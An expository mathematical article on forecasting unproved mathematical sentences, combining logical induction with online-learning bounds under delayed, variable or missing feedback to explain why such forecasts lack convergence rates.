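# Late and missing proofs: why forecasts of mathematical sentences lack convergence rates

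## Forecasting mathematical sentences before they are proved

Logical uncertainty is the uncertainty of a reasoner who knows the axioms and the rules of inference but has not had time to work out what follows from them. A forecaster in this position, whether a person or a program, assigns a probability to a mathematical sentence before anyone has proved or refuted it, and revises it as deduction continues. The study of such forecasts draws on mathematical logic and online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner makes a series of predictions and uses the answers to correct itself. Online learning has theorems on how fast such a learner improves, but comparable theorems for mathematical sentences are mostly missing, largely because a proof or refutation may come late or never.

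Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, give a task that shows the difficulty in its mildest form. On day $n$ the forecaster states a probability that the $10^n$-th decimal digit of pi is a 7, while a slow machine computes the digits in order. Suppose, as an illustration that is not in the paper, that the machine computes a million digits a day. For the first six days the forecaster can look the digit up. The digit for day 8 arrives on day 100, the digit for day 10 on day 10,000, and the digit for day 20 after $10^{14}$ days, or about 270 billion years. On day 10,000 the forecaster knows the outcomes of only ten of its 10,000 forecasts.

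The definition of pi determines whether a particular digit is a 7, so nothing about the digit is random. A sensible forecaster still gives a probability of roughly 10% that the digit is a 7 when the forecaster cannot compute it and no shortcut for guessing it is known. Once the forecaster can compute the digit, the probability moves close to 0% or 100%.

### Why probability theory leaves no room for doubt

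A reasoner who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi might give a 10% probability to its being a 7, but ordinary probability theory does not allow this. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Logical Induction*. Let $\phi$ be the sentence that the digit is a 7. If $\phi$ is true, then "1+1=2" logically implies $\phi$, meaning that the first cannot hold without the second. The laws of probability require $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$ whenever $A$ implies $B$, so the reasoner must be at least as sure of $\phi$ as of 1+1=2. If $\phi$ is false, the same argument applied to its negation forces the probability of $\phi$ to be 0. The reasoner must therefore assign either 0 or 1, and can choose correctly only by already knowing the digit.

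This problem does not arise for a coin tossed in another room. Thinking alone cannot tell the reasoner how the coin fell, so the reasoner waits for an observation and updates on it, whereas thinking alone is enough to find the digit. Good noticed the problem in 1950. Hacking in 1967 and Christiano in 2014 proposed relaxing the law until someone proves the implication, which permits doubt but does not determine which probability to state in the meantime.

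The traditional argument for the laws of probability hits the same obstacle. De Finetti argued that a reasoner who breaks these laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) repeat Eells's observation that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a reasoner just by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Anyone who has computed the digit can bet against the 10% and be certain to win. A reasoner would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every possible bookmaker, so the standard needs weakening before it can apply to anyone with finite time.

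### Forecast, answer, loss

Theorists of online learning score a forecaster on the outcomes, without having to settle which probability is correct. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, illustrate the protocol with a basketball player's free throws. In round $t$ the forecaster announces a probability $p_t$ that the throw will go in. The outcome $y_t$ is then revealed, 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and the forecaster incurs a loss that grows with the distance between $p_t$ and $y_t$. A common choice is the squared error, $(1-p_t)^2$ after a hit and $p_t^2$ after a miss. The guarantees cover every possible sequence of outcomes, so they don't require the throws to follow any law. That makes the protocol attractive for mathematics, where the outcomes are not random.

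A total loss means little by itself, because some sequences are harder than others. The usual yardstick is a class of experts, which are simply rival forecasting rules whose announcements the forecaster can see. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the expert who did best in hindsight:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(p_t,y_t)-\min_{1\le i\le m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(p^{\,i}_t,y_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $m$ the number of experts and $p^{\,i}_t$ the announcement of expert $i$ in round $t$. To take an invented case from the pi task, let one expert always say 10% and another always say 50%, and let exactly a tenth of 1,000 digits be 7s. Under squared error the first expert loses 90 in total and the second 250. A forecaster who loses 120 has a regret of 30.

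*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) states a classic guarantee for a game in which each round pays 0 or 1: with $m$ experts and $T$ rounds, some strategy keeps regret at or below $\sqrt{2T\log m}$, whatever an adversary does. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) cites a textbook bound of the same order that allows losses anywhere between 0 and 1 and holds for any set of experts, good or bad. Dividing the first bound by $T$ gives an average regret per round of at most $C/\sqrt{T}$, with $C=\sqrt{2\log m}$. For ten experts, $C$ is about 2.15, so the forecaster is at most about 0.021 per round behind the best expert after 10,000 rounds, and at most about 0.002 after a million.

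### What a rate is

A convergence rate here means an explicit bound on error as a function of the number $n$ of days or settled forecasts, such as $C/\sqrt{n}$. Anyone who wants the error below 0.01 can solve for $n$ and know in advance how long to wait.

"The error converges to zero" is a much weaker claim. It means that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is some day $N$ after which the error stays below $\varepsilon$, but it puts no limit on $N$. A forecaster whose forecasts are nonsense for $10^{100}$ days and perfect ever after converges in this sense. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) makes the practical objection that sensible scientists trust a method that is valid in the long run only if it converges at a reasonable rate. The paper is discussing probabilities that a computer can approximate ever more closely without any indication of how close it has come, and no theorem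 limits how long those approximations fluctuate as the computation runs.

Where do rates come from? Perdomo and Recht derive one in a few lines, and the derivation is worth following because it shows exactly where the answers enter. Suppose that the forecaster wants only the average forecast to match the average outcome. Write $d_t=y_t-p_t$ for the error in round $t$, and $S_t$ for the sum of the first $t$ errors. Round $T$ then changes the square of that sum by

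$$S_T^2-S_{T-1}^2=2\,d_T\,S_{T-1}+d_T^2.$$

The forecaster announces 1 if $S_{T-1}$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The product $d_T\,S_{T-1}$ then cannot be positive, whatever $y_T$ is, and $d_T^2$ is at most 1. So $S^2$ grows by at most 1 in each round, $S_T^2$ is at most $T$, and the gap between the two averages is at most $1/\sqrt{T}$. The rule is equivalent to repeating the previous outcome, starting from 0, and analyzing it in this form improves the bound to $1/T$.

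This is rather empty as forecasting, and Perdomo and Recht go on to more demanding targets, but the same mechanism applies to those. The forecaster corrects its accumulated past error, so it needs $S_{T-1}$, which depends on the outcome of every earlier forecast. On day 10,000 of the pi task, it would have ten of the 9,999 terms. It could not even repeat the previous outcome, because it would not know what that outcome was.

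Calibration is a target closer to what people want from a probability. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, gives the reading that a forecast of 0.8 should mean an event that happens about 80% of the time. Calibration error measures the departure from this. One sorts the forecasts by the probability announced, compares the expected with the actual number of hits in each group, and adds up the gaps:

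$$\mathrm{CalErr}_T=\sum_{p}\Bigl|\sum_{t\le T:\,p_t=p}(p-y_t)\Bigr|.$$

If 74 of 100 sentences rated 0.8 turn out true, that group contributes 6. If 13 of another 100 rated 0.1 turn out true, that group contributes 3. The total is then 9 over 200 forecasts.

Calibration error also has known rates, though they are slower and the best exponent is still open. The classical algorithms keep the total error over $T$ forecasts at order $T^{2/3}$, so the error per forecast shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. Dagan and colleagues showed in 2025 that a slightly smaller exponent is possible, and Zhang turned their existence argument into an algorithm with a running time of order $T^{7/2}\log T$. Dagan and colleagues also proved that no forecaster can guarantee less than order $T^{0.54389}$. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists an upper bound of order $T^{1/2}$ for smooth calibration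 error, a more forgiving variant. In Zhang's setting, as in the free-throw protocol, each outcome is revealed before the next forecast is due.

### Proofs as the source of answers

In the standard model, the answers for mathematical sentences come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that outputs more theorems each day. Garrabrant and colleagues define it as a nested sequence of finite sets $D_1\subseteq D_2\subseteq D_3\subseteq\cdots$, where $D_n$ holds everything output by day $n$. They picture a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

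A sentence is settled once the deductive process has proved or refuted it. The proof delay of a forecast is the number of days between the forecast and the day the sentence is settled, or infinity if the sentence is never settled. In the example from Peano arithmetic, a forecast made on day 50 about a theorem whose shortest proof takes 3,000 characters has a proof delay of 2,950 days.

*Logical Induction* defines a world as an assignment of true or false to every sentence of the language, whether or not the assignment is consistent. A world is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and respects propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A forecaster can rule out the other worlds before the sentence in question is settled. A plausible world can still be mathematically impossible. For example, until the deductive process has settled a given digit of pi, there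 are typically plausible worlds in which the digit is 7 and others in which it is not. The test for plausibility is mechanical, since a program can check which combinations of truth values $D_n$ still allows for any finite list of sentences.

Proofs can also give partial information about sentences. Suppose the theory proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but neither sentence alone. Then neither will ever be settled, but once the disjunction appears in $D_n$, no plausible world makes both false.

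### Prices and traders

These pieces make it possible to weaken the Dutch book standard so that a computable forecaster can meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability of a sentence $\phi$ as the price of a share that is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$, the forecaster must buy and sell these shares at its own stated probability, $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$. The sequence of its daily price lists is called a market.

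The bookmaker is replaced by a trader, a strategy that produces buy and sell orders each day in time polynomial in $n$. A trader sees all prices up to and including today's, and its orders must vary continuously with them. This continuity rules out a paradox involving sentences such as "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy that sentence at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every price of 50 cents or more, the forecaster could not set a price at which the trading stops. If the orders change gradually, there is a price in between at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

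To see what it means to exploit a market, take one that sells "1+1=2" at 50 cents for ever, and a trader who buys one share a day. Let $t$ be the day on which the deductive process puts out "1+1=2". On an earlier day $n$ some plausible world still makes the sentence false, so in the worst case the trader has lost $n/2$ dollars. From day $t$ every plausible world makes it true, all the shares are worth a dollar each, and the trader's net worth is $n/2$ dollars and rising. With $t=100$, an arbitrary choice, the trader is never down by more than 49.50 dollars and has gained 500 by day 1,000. The general definition follows this pattern. Write $T_i$ for the trades of day $i$ and $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ for their value in a world $\mathbb{W}$. A trader exploits the market if the set of values

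$$\Bigl\{\mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ plausible on day }n\Bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound: unlimited profit at limited risk.

Under the definition, a trader can exploit the market even if none of its shares ever pays out. In the case of the disjunction, a trader can buy ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for five dollars in all. Once the deductive process has output "$\phi$ or $\psi$", these shares are together worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world. If the prices never change, the trader can repeat the purchase forever and so exploit the market, even though neither sentence is ever decided.

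A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. The restriction to polynomial time makes this standard attainable by excluding traders who know every digit of pi. The best-known logical inductor is an algorithm called LIA. On each day $n$, LIA combines a growing list of polynomial-time traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which that trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. These gains total less than a dollar over all time, so no trader on the list can exploit the prices.

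Finite profits, however large, do not count as exploitation. If the forecaster had kept "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a billion days and then corrected the price to a dollar, the trader would have grown rich without exploiting the market. So the criterion alone does not limit how long the correction can take.

### The missing horizon

Every rate quoted above is a function of $T$, which in the free-throw protocol counts both forecasts and answers. A rate requires a horizon, a day or an event by which each forecast can be scored. Proofs have no fixed horizon, so Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor build a model in which a day's observations may reveal many earlier outcomes or none, and some outcomes are never revealed. The question is whether any substitute for the horizon restores a bound like $C/\sqrt{n}$, and what a forecaster gives up in exchange.

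An answer can fail to arrive on time in three ways, and the differences matter. It may be slow but predictable, like the digit of pi for day 20, whose arrival date the forecaster can work out in advance from the speed of the machine. It may be certain to arrive, but at an unknown time. If a program halts, for example, running it will eventually confirm that it does, but no general method can compute beforehand how long that will take. Or the answer may never arrive because the sentence is undecidable, meaning that the theory neither proves nor refutes it, so the forecast is never resolved.

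## What a delay costs when answers always arrive

The bounds of online learning still hold when answers are slow, as long as the number of forecasts still awaiting answers stays small compared with the number of days. This is easiest to see in a bound with a short proof, where we can find the step that uses the answers and withhold some of them. Defensive forecasting, which chooses each forecast to correct past errors, has such a bound.

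### Calibration without delay

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) turns calibration into a betting game. A player called Skeptic bets against the forecasts and grows rich if they disagree with the outcomes. In round $n$, Skeptic announces a continuous function $S_n(p)$, which gives the size of the bet at each possible forecast $p$. A negative value is a bet that the event won't happen. The forecaster then announces $p_n$, the outcome $y_n$ follows, and Skeptic's capital changes by $S_n(p_n)(y_n-p_n)$.

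The forecaster can stop this capital from ever growing. If $S_n$ is zero at some $p$, the forecaster announces that $p$, and Skeptic has no bet. If $S_n$ is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1, so Skeptic pays a full dollar for a share worth at most a dollar. If $S_n$ is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0, which works the same way in reverse. A continuous function leaves no other case. (The continuity of a trader's orders in logical induction serves the same purpose.)

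It remains to pick a betting function whose failure to make money implies good calibration. Write $e_i=y_i-p_i$ for the error of forecast $i$, and let a kernel $K(p,p')$ measure how similar two forecasts are. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-(p-p')^2/4\sigma^2)$, for example, is 1 for identical forecasts and close to 0 for forecasts many $\sigma$ apart. The betting function is

$$S_n(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}K(p,p_i)\,e_i.$$

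It is positive at $p$ if past forecasts near $p$ were too low on balance, and negative if they were too high. Vovk and colleagues call the resulting forecasting rule K29. They first ran it on 1,000 random bits with equal chances of 0 and 1. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which in round $n$ adds one to the number of 1s so far and divides by $n+1$. They then appended 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose but stayed around 0.5 for a while.

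An explicit bound for K29 comes from Vovk, in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*. Every kernel corresponds to a feature map $\Phi$, which turns each forecast into a vector, possibly with infinitely many coordinates, such that $K(p,p')$ is the inner product of $\Phi(p)$ and $\Phi(p')$. Let $E_n=\sum_{i\le n}e_i\,\Phi(p_i)$ be the total error, with each error pointing in the direction of its forecast. Expanding the square gives

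$$\lVert E_n\rVert^2=\lVert E_{n-1}\rVert^2+2\,e_n\,S_n(p_n)+e_n^2\,K(p_n,p_n).$$

The middle term is twice Skeptic's gain in round $n$, which the forecaster has kept at or below zero. If the feature vectors have length one, as they do for the Gaussian kernel, the last term is at most 1. So the square grows by at most 1 per round, and

$$\lVert E_n\rVert\le\sqrt n\qquad\text{for every } n.$$

The error per forecast is at most $1/\sqrt n$. The free-throw rule in the previous section is the special case in which every forecast has the same feature, so all errors point the same way. Perdomo and Recht also derive regret bounds from this inequality by choosing features that record how an outcome would change the loss.

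Adding $\tfrac12K(p,p)(1-2p)$ to $S_n(p)$ pulls the forecasts slightly toward 0.5 and halves the bound to $\sqrt n/2$. Vovk calls this version K29\*. More precisely, when the features have length one, K29\* keeps $\lVert E_n\rVert^2$ at or below $\sum p_i(1-p_i)$. An adversary who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast can always keep $\lVert E_n\rVert^2$ at or above the same sum, so no forecasting rule can guarantee a better bound in terms of that sum.

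To get from $E_n$ to calibration, one replaces the group of forecasts that are exactly 0.8 by a weight function $f$ that is 1 near 0.8 and fades to zero on either side. Suppose that $f$ is 1 between 0.79 and 0.81 and falls in a straight line to zero at 0.71 and 0.89. For a kernel suited to functions of limited steepness, Vovk's formula then gives

$$\Bigl|\sum_{i\le n}f(p_i)\,e_i\Bigr|\le 2.9\sqrt n,$$

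where the 2.9 is rounded and belongs to this particular $f$. After 10,000 forecasts the weighted errors sum to at most about 290. If the weights themselves add up to 5,000, the forecasts near 0.8 miss the actual frequency of hits by at most 0.058 on average. If only 200 forecasts fall near 0.8, the bound is useless for that group. In general a group needs many more than $\sqrt n$ members before the inequality says anything about it.

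The fading edges are necessary. Dawid constructed a sequence in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low and every other forecast too high, so a deterministic forecaster fails any test that separates the two groups with a sharp boundary. On this sequence, defensive forecasts approach 0.5, where a continuous weight function gives nearly the same weight to forecasts on either side. A forecaster can achieve calibration with sharp groups by randomly rounding the forecasts to a grid. With a grid of about $n^{1/3}$ points, Perdomo and Recht's bound on the error at each grid point is of order $n^{2/3}$.

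Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. If the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Vovk's kernels can also compare whatever the forecaster knows about each case. If that includes whether the round is odd or even, the bound covers the odd and even rounds separately. For mathematical sentences, the kernel could likewise compare logical form or length.

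As with the free-throw rule, choosing $p_n$ is the step that requires every past answer, because $S_n(p)$ contains the outcomes of all $n-1$ earlier forecasts.

### A constant delay

Suppose every answer takes $d$ extra days, so that the answer to the forecast of day $t$ arrives at the end of day $t+d$. Weinberger and Ordentlich solved this case in 2002 by running $d+1$ separate copies of a procedure designed for immediate answers and using them in turn. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes and extends this method. With $d=2$, copy A forecasts on days 1, 4 and 7, copy B on days 2, 5 and 8, and copy C on days 3, 6 and 9. The answer for day 1 arrives at the end of day 3, before copy A forecasts again on day 4. In the same way, every copy receives the answer to each forecast before it makes its next one.

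Each copy makes about $n/(d+1)$ forecasts. If the procedure has regret at most $f(n)$ after $n$ rounds without delay, the copies together have regret at most

$$(d+1)\,f\!\left(\frac{n}{d+1}\right).$$

For $f(n)=C\sqrt n$ this comes to $C\sqrt{(d+1)n}$, so the delay multiplies the regret by $\sqrt{d+1}$. With a delay of 99 days, the forecaster who was at most 0.021 per round behind the best of ten experts after 10,000 rounds can be 0.21 per round behind. The copies share nothing, so each has to learn from a hundredth of the answers.

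The device also works for the calibration bound, although this application is not in the papers of Vovk or Joulani and colleagues. The total error $E_n$ is the sum of the copies' error vectors, and a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. Each copy's vector has length at most $\sqrt{n/(d+1)}$, so

$$\frac{\lVert E_n\rVert}{n}\le\sqrt{\frac{d+1}{n}}.$$

After 10,000 forecasts, the error per forecast is at most 0.01 without delay, 0.1 with a delay of 99 days, and 1 with a delay of 9,999 days. The last bound is vacuous because no error can exceed 1. At that delay, each of the 10,000 copies has made a single forecast, and no answer has influenced any of these forecasts.

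Weinberger and Ordentlich showed that no method can avoid the factor $\sqrt{d+1}$ in general. An adversary can divide the days into blocks of $d+1$ and give every day in a block the same outcome. The first answer from a block then arrives only after the forecaster has made its last forecast in that block. This makes the game equivalent to one with $n/(d+1)$ rounds and stakes $d+1$ times as high, which raises the smallest regret that any forecaster can guarantee by a factor of $\sqrt{d+1}$. Their argument covers games with full information, where each answer reveals the loss of every expert. Forecasting mathematical sentences is such a game, because a sentence's truth value determines the loss for every announced probability.

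### Variable delays

Proofs take varying amounts of time, so the copies cannot take fixed turns. Joulani and colleagues instead use a pool of copies that grows as needed, in an algorithm called BOLD (Black-box Online Learning under Delayed feedback). A copy is busy from when it makes a forecast until the answer arrives. Each day BOLD assigns the new forecast to a free copy, or creates a new copy if all are busy. When an answer arrives, BOLD passes it to the copy that made the forecast.

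Take five forecasts with delays of 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0 days:

- On day 1 BOLD creates copy A, which stays busy until the end of day 5.
- On day 2 A is busy, so BOLD creates copy B, which stays busy until the end of day 4.
- On day 3 both are busy, so BOLD creates copy C, whose answer arrives the same day.
- On day 4 C is free and makes the forecast. Its answer arrives at the end of the day, as does B's.
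- On day 5 B and C are both free, and either of them can make the forecast.

BOLD needed three copies because at most two forecasts were outstanding when a new one was due. In general, let $G_t$ be the number of outstanding forecasts when the forecaster makes forecast $t$, and let $G$ be the largest $G_t$ up to day $n$. BOLD creates a new copy only when every existing one is busy, so it ends up with exactly $G+1$ copies. For a constant delay $d$, $G$ equals $d$ once enough days have passed, and BOLD reduces to the interleaved copies.

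The regret bound has the same shape as before, with $G$ in place of $d$:

$$R_n\le(G+1)\,f\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right).$$

The proof has two steps. First, the total regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets, because the total compares the forecaster with one expert over all $n$ days, while the sum compares each copy with the expert who did best on that copy's own days, which is a harder comparison. Second, the sum of the copies' regret bounds is largest when all copies have made equally many forecasts, because bounds such as $\sqrt n$ are concave, meaning that they flatten out as $n$ grows. Both steps carry over to the calibration bound, again with the length of a sum of vectors in place of the regret, and give an error per forecast of at most $\sqrt{(G+1)/n}$.

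Measuring the cost by $G$ has an advantage when a few answers take very long. If the delays are independent random draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$, Joulani and colleagues show that the expected value of $G$ is at most

$$\mu+2\ln n+\sqrt{4\mu\ln n}+1,$$

even if the distribution allows arbitrarily long delays. For a mean delay of 99 days and 10,000 forecasts this is about 179. The error per forecast is then at most about 0.13, compared with 0.1 when every delay is exactly 99 days. The formula requires the mean to be finite.

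### Adversarial and random outcomes

In the results so far, the outcomes could follow any pattern, and the delay multiplied the regret. Joulani and colleagues found that when the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, like tosses of one coin, the delay only adds to the regret, which is a much smaller increase.

Their algorithm for random outcomes uses a single copy of the procedure and a queue of answers for each possible action. Whenever the procedure wants to try an action, it takes an answer from that action's queue. If the queue is empty, the algorithm keeps playing the action until an answer to it arrives, and stores the surplus answers for later. This works because one answer about an action is as good as another when all of them come from the same distribution. It makes no difference to the procedure which day an answer belongs to. The price of the delay is the number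 of times that the algorithm plays an inferior action while waiting:

$$\mathbb E[R_n]\le\mathbb E[R_n^{\text{no delay}}]+\sum_i\Delta_i\,\mathbb E[G_i],$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much worse action $i$ is than the best action on average, and $G_i$ is the largest number of missing answers about action $i$.

A delay can raise the regret bound much more when outcomes are adversarial than when they are random. Suppose there are two actions, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the procedure's regret after 10,000 rounds without delay is at most 100. If outcomes are random, a constant delay of 99 rounds raises the bound to at most 199. If they are adversarial and the bound without delay grows like $\sqrt n$, the same delay raises it to 1,000 with BOLD. Mesterharm had found a similar contrast in 2005 and 2007, measuring the delay by the stretches of time in which no answer arrives. The average stretch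 multiplies the regret for adversarial outcomes, and the longest stretch adds to it for random ones.

The adversary in the block argument exploits the delay by changing the outcome just as the answers about the previous block arrive, whereas random outcomes are not timed this way. Mathematical sentences are not independent random draws, so a forecaster who claimed the additive penalty for them would need a reason to think the settled sentences are representative of the outstanding ones.

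### Total delay

A single day with many outstanding forecasts can raise $G$, even if the forecaster has almost no backlog on other days. Later bounds avoid this by using the total delay $D$, the sum of all delays up to day $n$, with any delay that runs past day $n$ cut off there. Quanrud and Khashabi proved such a bound in 2015 for gradient descent. In this method the forecaster keeps adjustable numbers, such as the weights it gives to the experts. Each answer reveals the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and the forecaster shifts its numbers a little the opposite way. Quanrud and Khashabi apply every gradient as soon as it arrives, however old it is. Lin, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) report in *Online Nonsubmodular Minimization with Delayed Costs* that the regret is then of order $\sqrt{n+D}$.

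The total delay $D$ equals the sum of the $G_t$, because both count the pairs of forecasts in which the first is still outstanding when the forecaster makes the second. In the example with delays of 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0, the numbers of outstanding forecasts are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and both lists add up to 6. Since $G_t$ is never more than $G$, $D$ is at most $Gn$, and $\sqrt{n+D}$ is at most $\sqrt{(G+1)n}$.

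Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays*, show where the total delay enters. Their forecaster adds up the gradients it has received and picks the weights that minimize this sum plus a penalty, which a learning rate $\eta$ makes stronger or weaker. Each missing gradient of length at most 1 displaces the choice by at most $\eta$. If $h$ is the size of the penalty at the best choice in hindsight, the regret is at most

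$$\frac{h}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(1+2G_t)=\frac{h}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}(n+2D).$$

A high learning rate makes the first term small but makes the forecaster more sensitive to missing answers. The learning rate that best balances these effects gives a regret of $\sqrt{2h(n+2D)}$.

The same quantity $n+2D$ appears if one runs defensive forecasting with a single copy and ignores the missing answers. This derivation does not come from the papers, but it is short. The forecaster computes $S_n(p)$ from the settled forecasts alone and chooses $p_n$ so that this part of the middle term is not positive. The outstanding forecasts contribute the rest of the middle term, which is at most $2G_n$ when the features have length one. So the square of the total error grows by at most $1+2G_n$ on day $n$, and

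$$\frac{\lVert E_n\rVert}{n}\le\frac{\sqrt{n+2D}}{n}.$$

With a constant delay of 99 days and 10,000 forecasts, this bound is 0.14, somewhat worse than the 0.1 from a hundred interleaved copies. If instead 99 forecasts are outstanding on 1,000 of the days and none on the others, the total delay is 99,000 and the bound drops to 0.046. The bound for BOLD stays at 0.1 because $G$ is still 99.

The maximum delay, by contrast, is a poor measure. Hsieh and colleagues point out that if the first answer is lost and all others arrive immediately, the maximum delay is $n-1$ although only one forecast is ever outstanding. With 10,000 forecasts, a calibration bound based on the maximum delay is 1, while the bound based on $G$ is 0.014.

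### From delayed to immediate answers with one copy

BOLD has to store $G+1$ copies of its procedure, and some other methods require the delays to be specified in advance. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, use one copy and don't need to know the delays in advance. They place forecasts and answers as separate events on a continuous timeline and feed the answers to the procedure in the order they arrive. The procedure changes its choice only when an answer arrives.

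The regret then splits into two parts. One is the regret the procedure would have if it faced the same losses in order of arrival, with no delay. The other is the drift, which depends on how far the procedure's choice moves between making a forecast and processing its answer. A procedure that changes its choice slowly has little drift but learns slowly. The problem of delayed answers thus reduces to one with immediate answers and a penalty for changing the choice, and any algorithm for that problem yields one for delayed answers.

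With standard methods inside the wrapper, Ryabchenko and colleagues obtain a regret of order $\sqrt n+\sqrt D$, the same order as Quanrud and Khashabi's bound. No better order is possible in general, because the best rate for a constant delay $d$ is of order $\sqrt{(d+1)n}$. The results require convex losses with bounded slopes and a bounded range of choices.

Regret can grow more slowly if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as some fixed parabola, as the squared error of a forecast does. The regret is then of order $\ln n$ plus the smaller of $G\ln n$ and $\sqrt D$. With nine forecasts outstanding throughout 10,000 days, $G\ln n$ is about 83 and $\sqrt D$ about 300, ignoring constants. But this faster rate also depends on $G$ staying small, because the best possible regret for a constant delay $d$ is of order $(d+1)\ln n$, which exceeds $n$ once the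 delay is comparable to the number of days.

### How fast delays may grow

Whether these bounds shrink over time depends on how fast $G$ grows. Suppose the forecast made on day $t$ has a delay of $t^\gamma$ days, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. On day $n$, roughly the last $n^\gamma$ days' forecasts are outstanding, so the calibration bound $\sqrt{(G+1)/n}$ is about $n^{-(1-\gamma)/2}$. This goes to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1. The following figures come from this formula, not from a paper.

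| Delay of the forecast of day $t$ | Days until the bound reaches 0.1 | Days until the bound reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 10,000 |
| $t^{0.5}$ | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |
| $t^{0.75}$ | $10^8$ | $10^{16}$ |
| $t^{0.9}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{40}$ |
| $t$ | never | never |

As delays grow, the convergence rate becomes useless in practice long before it disappears. With delays of $t^{0.9}$ days, the error still has an explicit bound, but a forecaster who makes one forecast a day would have to wait $10^{40}$ days for an error of 0.01.

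Lin and colleagues prove the same threshold for another task, in which a learner chooses a subset of a fixed collection of items in each round and learns that subset's loss later. If delays grow more slowly than $t^\gamma$, the regret after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T^{1+\gamma}}$, apart from a factor that depends on the number of items. Dividing by $T$ gives the average regret per round, which again has the exponent $-(1-\gamma)/2$.

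If delays are proportional to time, the bound stops shrinking. With a delay of $ct$ days, a fraction $c/(1+c)$ of the answers is always missing, and the bound levels off at $\sqrt{c/(1+c)}$. For $c=1$, half of the answers are missing and the bound stays near 0.71. For $c=0.01$, it stays near 0.1, which is still a modest guarantee. In the pi task, where delays grow exponentially, almost all answers are missing and the bound is close to 1.

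When delays grow in proportion to time, no algorithm can forecast well against every sequence of outcomes. Weinberger and Ordentlich's block argument extends to this case, though the extension is not theirs. Suppose the answer for day $t$ arrives at the end of day $2t$. An adversary divides the days into blocks that double in length: day 1, days 2 to 3, days 4 to 7, days 8 to 15, and so on. The adversary tosses a fair coin once for each block and gives every day in the block that outcome. The answer for day 8 arrives at the end of day 16, after its block is over, so the forecaster knows nothing about a block while forecasting it. If the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, the forecaster's expected loss is half a point every day.

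We can compare this forecaster with two experts, one who always says 0 and one who always says 1. The most recent block contains more than half of the days so far, and one of the experts is right on every day of it. Averaged over the coin tosses, the better expert's total loss at the end of a block is at least $n/4$ below the forecaster's, so the average regret is at least 0.25 at the end of every block. Any positive result for delays of this size has to restrict the outcomes, weaken the comparison with the experts, or use a unit other than days.

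### What the bounds assume

All these guarantees assume that answers arrive, although a few missing answers do little harm. In BOLD, each answer that never arrives keeps one copy busy forever and raises $G$ by one. But if a fixed share of the sentences is undecidable, the number of outstanding forecasts grows in proportion to $n$, which has the same effect as delays proportional to time.

The bounds differ in what else the delays may depend on. The theorem for BOLD assumes the delays do not depend on the forecasts. Delays determine which copy is free on which day, so a forecast that influenced them could also influence which outcomes each copy faces later. The procedure inside a copy may have no guarantee in that case. Ryabchenko and colleagues assume the adversary fixes all losses and delays before the first round. The adversary may link the two, for instance by giving every false sentence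 a longer delay, but cannot react to the forecasts. The one-copy version of defensive forecasting needs neither assumption, since its inequality holds day by day for whatever outcomes and delays occur.

The additive penalty for random outcomes also requires the delays to be independent of the outcomes. Suppose that half of a forecaster's sentences are true, and that true sentences take one day to settle and false ones take 100. Every answer that arrives during the first 100 days is "true", so a forecaster who treats these answers as a fair sample will conclude that all the sentences are true. Deduction can easily produce this bias, since a proof and a refutation may differ greatly in length.

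Turning any of these bounds into a rate requires knowing in advance a limit on the delays. The algorithm of Ryabchenko and colleagues runs without such a limit, and the forecaster can always count how many forecasts are outstanding today. But $\sqrt{(G+1)/n}$ is a function of $n$ alone only if something is known about how large $G$ will be on day $n$. Without that, the forecaster can calculate its guarantee so far, but not how many days it will take to bring the error below 0.01.

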